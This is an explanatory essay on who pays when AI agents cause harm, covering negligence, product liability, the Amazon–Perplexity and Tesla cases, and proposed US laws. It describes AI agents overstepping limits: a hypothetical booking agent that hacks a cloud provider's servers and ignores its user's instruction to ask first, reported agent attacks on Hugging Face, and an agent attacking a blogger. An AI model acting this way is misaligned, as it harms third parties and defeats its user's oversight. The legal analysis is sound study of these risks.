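There are good reasons to doubt that this would have been enough. Unlike Uber's test division, which had no safety department, OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, an internal safety advisory group and a board committee. Its researchers also see many strange things, and the one observation that mattered was harder to pick out then than it is in hindsight. A risk assessor in May would have had no precedent for hundreds of agents attacking a company together, and might well have rated the messages as a curiosity.

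The repeated misses make this defence less convincing. If an organisation recognises and passes on a serious warning half the time, and the opportunities in May, June and early July were independent, the probability of missing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If it passes on such warnings one time in five, the probability is 0.8³, or about 51%. The opportunities were probably not independent, since the same unclear categories could have misled everyone, but a safety management system is supposed to find shared weaknesses of that sort.

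It therefore seems plausible, though far from certain, that a working system would have caught the problem in May. The case is much stronger for July, because by then the agents had put a service out of action, and a safety management system would require someone to assess a change such as restarting the tests before it was made. The person who approved the restart should have had to ask whether anybody had seen the agents behave like this before, and the team from May could have told them.

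## Who pays or is punished when an agent causes harm

The victim of a break-in pays to repair the damage unless the law makes someone else pay. Lawyers can try to shift the cost in several ways, most of them older than software. A simple hypothetical break-in helps show where each one works and where it fails.

### A class that opens at midnight

The case comes from IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of a working group from Singapore's legal community. Alice uses an agent from company Y for everyday jobs such as booking restaurants. She has given it a link to a document, stored with a cloud company, Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

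Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document that contains her details. It breaks into Z's servers to get them. The break-in causes more downtime, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Thieves use the leaked data to impersonate some of these customers, who lose money too.

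The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Z or its customers would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than it should have, and so caused them a loss of a foreseeable kind.

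Company Y could foresee that a badly built agent might harm people it had never dealt with. But Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship before they impose a duty of care, and Y has none with Z or Z's other customers. If Y owed them a duty, it would seem to owe one to everybody whose data an agent might reach, and judges are reluctant to go that far. Z could reply that Y sells its agent to the public on a large scale and knows that people expect Y to keep fixing the agent's weaknesses. Alice is much closer to Z, as its customer, so the duty may be easiest to establish against her, even though she has the least control over the agent and probably the least money.

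Whether a defendant took enough care depends largely on what it controlled.

| Party | What it could have done | Was it careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; warn Y about known weaknesses | Depends on its training and tests, which outsiders can rarely see |
| Supplier of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | Probably not, since the tool worked correctly |
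| Company Y | Test how often the agent ignores instructions; build in human approval | Possibly, if it tested too little or relied on a warning |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first; watch it work | Probably not, since she gave the instruction and can't watch it all night |
| Cloud company Z | Secure its servers | Probably not, since it took the industry's usual precautions |

The working group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Y and the model developer are therefore the most likely to pay, but they also hold most of the evidence. Some members thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to show what had gone wrong inside a trained model. Others replied that courts have long dealt with missing evidence and multiple defendants.

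Even a careless defendant pays only for losses that its carelessness caused. If Alice had forgotten her usual instruction, she could point out that the agent would probably have ignored it anyway. This defence depends on how far a court trusts the agent's written reasoning. Y could similarly argue that the agent would have got around any reasonable safeguard.

For someone to be liable, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it came about need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case that Singapore's courts have followed, a paraffin lamp left by Post Office workers fell into an open manhole and caused an explosion that burned a boy. The Post Office was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Some of the working group reasoned similarly that a company using a trading agent should expect financial losses, even if it never imagined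 that the agent would steal from other people's accounts.

Z would therefore describe its loss broadly, as financial damage from an agent with internet access, while Y would describe it narrowly, as a burglary by a booking assistant. A judge could accept either description. But Y's position has weakened since IMDA's paper appeared in May, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A company that now sells an agent with similar abilities can hardly claim that nobody had thought of such a break-in.

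If everyone took reasonable care, Z and its customers bear their own losses. The working group considered this possible even in Alice's case and did not agree on who should pay instead.

### An employer's liability

Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. If Alice's assistant had been Omar, a human employee of company Y, and he had climbed through a window at Z's office to get her card details, Y would argue that it never hired him to commit burglary. Z would reply that he did it to finish a job Y had given him. Courts consider how closely the wrong was connected with the work, so Z would have an arguable case.

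With software, the claim fails earlier, because the employer pays for a wrong that the employee committed, and an AI agent can't commit one since it is not a legal person. Judges have generally treated computers as tools. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites a 1972 American decision that held an insurance company to a policy renewal made by its computer.

Treating the computer as a tool works well when it does what somebody programmed or asked it to do. Sookman, quoting his own textbook, traces the intention behind a computer's acts to its programming and use. But nobody programmed Alice's agent to break into Z's servers, and she was using it to book a class. It is also unclear whose tool the agent was, since Alice gave the orders and Y supplied it.

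A legislature could adapt the rule by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. Britain's rules for driverless cars use an imaginary human driver in much the same way. Company Y might then have to pay Z without any proof that Y had been careless.

### Defective products

A manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Singapore's rules of this kind are narrow and don't cover losses from AI, so they would not help anyone in Alice's case. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) goes much further for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that this includes AI systems and software that runs as an online service. If company Y launched its agent in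 Lisbon in January 2027, Y would be liable as the manufacturer. The model's developer might also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

The directive would still cover very few of the losses here. Only individuals can claim, so Z, a company, gets nothing. Its customers can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or the destruction or corruption of data, unless they use the property or data for work. But leaking data doesn't destroy or corrupt it, and money lost to identity theft isn't property damage. Most victims would have to claim under data protection law or ordinary negligence instead.

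The customers would be in a much stronger position if the agent had deleted their family photos. They would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Once their claim looked plausible, a court could order Y to disclose evidence, and if Y didn't, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The court would also presume a defect if the agent had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the customers would only have to show that one was likely.

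Y could try to rebut these presumptions, but it couldn't escape liability by pointing to its terms of use or to a third party who had contributed to the harm. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that will be hard to argue for an agent launched after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Paying without fault

The working group also discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. English judges decided in 1868 that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, however careful they were. Some members saw an agent's unexpected behaviour as a similar escape. Others objected to calling AI agents dangerous things, and a court might well agree with them about consumer software that books restaurants.

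A new law could make the model developer, Y and other companies in the chain strictly liable as a group. One of them would pay the victims at once and then recover part of the money from the others. Victims would no longer need to find out which company made the mistake. The companies, which understand the technology better, would argue about that among themselves.

The main objection is that compensation could be unlimited, because one agent can harm many strangers. The working group considered capping the amount, covering only high-risk uses, or paying only victims within a set number of steps from the agent. In Alice's case, Z would probably receive compensation under a one-step limit, but the customers whose data leaked would not.

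Some members also worried that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a company that halves its accidents also halves its compensation payments. The worry that users would become careless is more serious, though a law could reduce compensation for users who contributed to their own losses.

### Blaming the software

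Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the website contradicted this. The airline argued that the chatbot was separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

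*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker precedent for AI agents than its fame suggests. According to a report that Sookman cites, the chatbot did not use AI. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not consider whether careful testing would have been a defence. The case still shows that a company can't avoid responsibility merely by calling its software a separate entity.

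California put a similar rule into law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it has applied since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under the statute's text (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026), defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault.

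If Alice's case arose in California, Y therefore couldn't defend itself simply by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue, with much of the same evidence, that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, and the victims would still have to prove negligence.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon, but on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals court decision on AI agents under the federal act.

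The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Since Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers, the judges concluded that the user had accessed them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person".

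The ruling doesn't protect developers in general. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or connects directly from the developer's servers. The judges also left open claims based on contract or negligence. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling stood after a further decision on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court.

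Under this reasoning, Z might have no claim against either Alice or Y under this law. If the agent worked through Alice's computer, a court might say that she, not Y, accessed Z's servers. But the law covers only intentional access, and Alice didn't intend it, since she was asleep and had told the agent to ask first.

### Dividing the fault with a driver

A verdict against Tesla shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a machine's maker and a careless user. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

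In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage others. Punitive damages make up most of the total of about $243 million that Tesla has to pay, although the jury found McGee twice as responsible.

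The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla, which blames the crash on the driver's recklessness, appealed. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had a false idea of how safe it was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which three states ask the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. On 9 November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

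If the verdict stands, having a human formally in charge will not always protect a manufacturer. McGee did not become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes, because the jury also considered what Tesla had done. Alice would probably deserve a smaller share of the blame than McGee, since she took a sensible precaution and her agent ignored it.

### A guilty mind

Criminal law fits AI agents poorly because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intent to harm or awareness of a serious risk. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank can be guilty in the usual way, but nobody gave such an order in Alice's case. Courts in the United States can often convict a company based on an employee's intent, but no employee of Y intended the break-in. "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" one of the judges asked at the hearing in Amazon's case, according to a report on Stockopedia.

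Because a program has no state of mind, civil courts have sometimes considered its programmer's. IMDA's paper discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault at the exchange, a trading program sold Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades, but had to show that the other side knew of the mistake. The majority examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not known of the mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake.

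Neither approach would establish a guilty mind in Alice's case. The people who built her agent did not write down its plan for getting the card details, so their knowledge reveals little about it. Asking what a reasonable person would have recognised is a test for negligence. Most people think a conviction should require more than negligence, because a conviction condemns a particular person and may take away their freedom. Judges also tend to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which was one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons for siding with Perplexity.

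At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for hacking that no human intended. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports this testimony. The next day Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three main ways. As MeriTalk describes them:

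- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable for failing to provide reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The first two kinds of liability would be criminal as well as civil. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the break-in. In Alice's case, they could ask what Y or the model developer knew about the agent's hacking skills and what safeguards each had provided. Alice would probably not be liable, since she had no reason to think her booking assistant would attack a server.

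Under the bill, it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to cause damage recklessly, because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway. The bill's phrase "had reason to know" could also expose an engineer to prison for overlooking something, which is closer to negligence than to a guilty mind. Murphy has said that company heads should face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly, but a judge might prefer to fine the company unless an executive had ignored clear warnings.

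The bill is not yet law and may never be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Company Y's terms say that users remain responsible for the agent's actions, which may sometimes be unexpected. Business customers face similar terms. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

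Such a clause can be fair when both sides understand the risk. A bank that chooses an agent's tasks and limits may be better able than the developer to prevent some mistakes, and it can negotiate a lower price in return for accepting the risk. A contract can also reduce the damage. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

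Alice can't negotiate the terms or test the agent. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, she bears the risk. Many places limit such clauses for this reason. Singapore has laws on unfair contract terms, and under the EU directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid compensating an injured person. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, expects courts to look closely at broad disclaimers, which it thinks may not hold up. In the United States, an earlier bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin would class AI systems as products. Its table of contents, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, lists a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

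A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so Y's terms can't stop Z from suing Y. They might let Y recover any damages it pays Z from Alice, if a court accepts that she agreed to this and that the term is fair. Y could also argue that its disclaimer means it never owed anyone a duty of care, but this seems unconvincing against Z, which never saw the terms.

### Companies, dogs and ships

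Attributing everything an agent does to a person or company would avoid some of these difficulties. Victims would always have somebody to sue, and nobody could avoid responsibility by citing the software's autonomy. Daniel Gervais and John Nay suggested in 2023 that AI could be placed inside a legal entity such as a company, which would give claimants a specific party to sue.

The main objection is that attribution alone does not settle who should pay. Attributing the break-in to Alice would be simple but unfair. Y is a better choice, but Y might have bought a model whose developer concealed its weaknesses. If the harm is attributed to a new company set up for the agent, that company may own almost nothing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Senate bill S. 5051 would let users appoint agents to represent them with websites and online shops, but does not address when such an agent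 can legally bind its user.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that borrows from medieval English law on animals. It classifies an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether somebody can answer for it:

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: the owner pays for mistakes | Fox: society mostly tolerates it |
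| Higher risk | Pit bull: strict rules, and the owner is liable | Wolf: keep it away from anything dangerous |

The proposal compares AI systems to dogs that pose different levels of risk. New York City's business chatbot was low-risk, like a Pomeranian. It told people that they could legally serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, but the city was clearly responsible for correcting it. An AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, like a pit bull. The proposal's best feature is that it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI has a mind, just as medieval villagers could manage the risk from dogs without settling what dogs understood.

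Regulators have to classify an agent before it does harm, but a dangerous agent can look harmless until then. The same model may book classes for one customer and test the security of servers for another. Classifying agents by what they can do, rather than by how they are advertised, would work better, but it might put nearly every capable agent in the dangerous category.

Limited legal personhood would make the agent itself legally responsible for harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can divide up as it finds useful. An agent could be sued without having the right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it is conscious. The paper compares this with maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage if its owner is far away or hidden behind other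 companies. Its central case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize the agent's money or order somebody to shut down its software.

Unlike a ship, which is valuable and can only be in one harbour at a time, software may have no money to seize and may have copies running in several countries. Personhood could also give companies the excuse that the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. If Alice's agent were a legal person with $500, Y might tell Z to collect the $500 and leave Y alone. The proposal is much more persuasive for an agent that has no owner, provided that personhood never releases anyone who built or deployed the agent from liability.

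### Compulsory insurance

A law could require companies to insure their agents, as many countries require drivers to insure their cars. Victims could then receive money even if the company that harmed them went bankrupt. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect an agent before covering it and to charge less if the company used good safeguards. A small company that knows little about AI safety might learn more from its insurer's conditions than from a general duty to be careful.

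Insurers need to know how often accidents happen, though, and agents have a short record. They also rely on losses being spread out. Imagine an insurer that covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect to pay

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never have to pay more than $20 million in a year. But if all the shops use the same model, one flaw might affect them all at once. A 1% chance of this gives the same average of $10 million, but the insurer then pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one, which few insurers could survive without help.

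Weinstock suggests insurance pools funded by the industry or compensation funds run by governments. The EU directive allows compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is bankrupt or no longer exists, preferably without public money. A fund can pay victims quickly, but it does little to encourage safety if every company contributes the same amount. Requiring companies to contribute more if their agents are more capable, and less if they have good safeguards, would partly solve this problem.

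### What liability does for prevention

Hawley predicts that AI companies would be more careful if they had to pay for what their agents did. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says they might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models. A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose company Y could buy monitoring for $2 million a year that would reduce the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 4%. This would prevent an average of

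(0.10 − 0.04) × $50 million = $3 million

of harm a year, so the monitoring is worth buying. If Y always had to pay for a break-in, it would have a good reason to buy it. If victims could prove negligence only half of the time, Y would save an average of just $1.5 million, and the monitoring would look like a waste of money. So making proof easier, as the EU directive does, can prevent harm as well as help victims.

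Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company owns. In the same calculation, if Y owned only $20 million, it could lose no more than that, and the monitoring would save it an average of $1.2 million a year. Punitive damages wouldn't help, because Y couldn't pay those either. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals could cost more than even a very large company owns, and money can't fully compensate for deaths. Rules that require safeguards in advance are therefore more important where the possible harm is very large.

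Liability can also discourage useful products. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups fear the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports a reply from an association of victims' lawyers, who say liability encourages companies to make better and safer products. Both can be right, depending on the size of the award. Damages that match the harm give a company a reason to prevent whatever harm is worth preventing. Much higher damages can make sense if most victims never sue, but otherwise they may keep a company from selling a product that does more good than harm.

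Lawsuits are slow as well. The Key Largo crash happened in 2019, the jury reached its verdict in 2025, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a court may be deciding whether an agent was defective years after its developer withdrew it. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence how developers build the next model, but a regulator that can stop a service immediately, as California's DMV did on the freeways, protects people better from a fault that is still causing harm.

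Finally, victims can't sue an operator they can't identify. Scott Shambaugh never learned who was running the agent that attacked him in a blog post, and a fraudster would take much more care to stay hidden. Weinstock wants high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and list what the agents are allowed to do. CyberScoop describes a Senate bill that would require companies that provide agents to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. Neither measure would stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, but websites could refuse agents that carry no identification.

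The EU directive deals with a similar problem for ordinary products. If a victim can't identify a manufacturer or other liable company in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold the product. If the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month, the shop is liable. A similar rule for companies that rent out servers or sell access to models would give them a good reason to know their customers. The rule would have to protect the names of people who did nothing wrong, perhaps by letting only a court ask for them.
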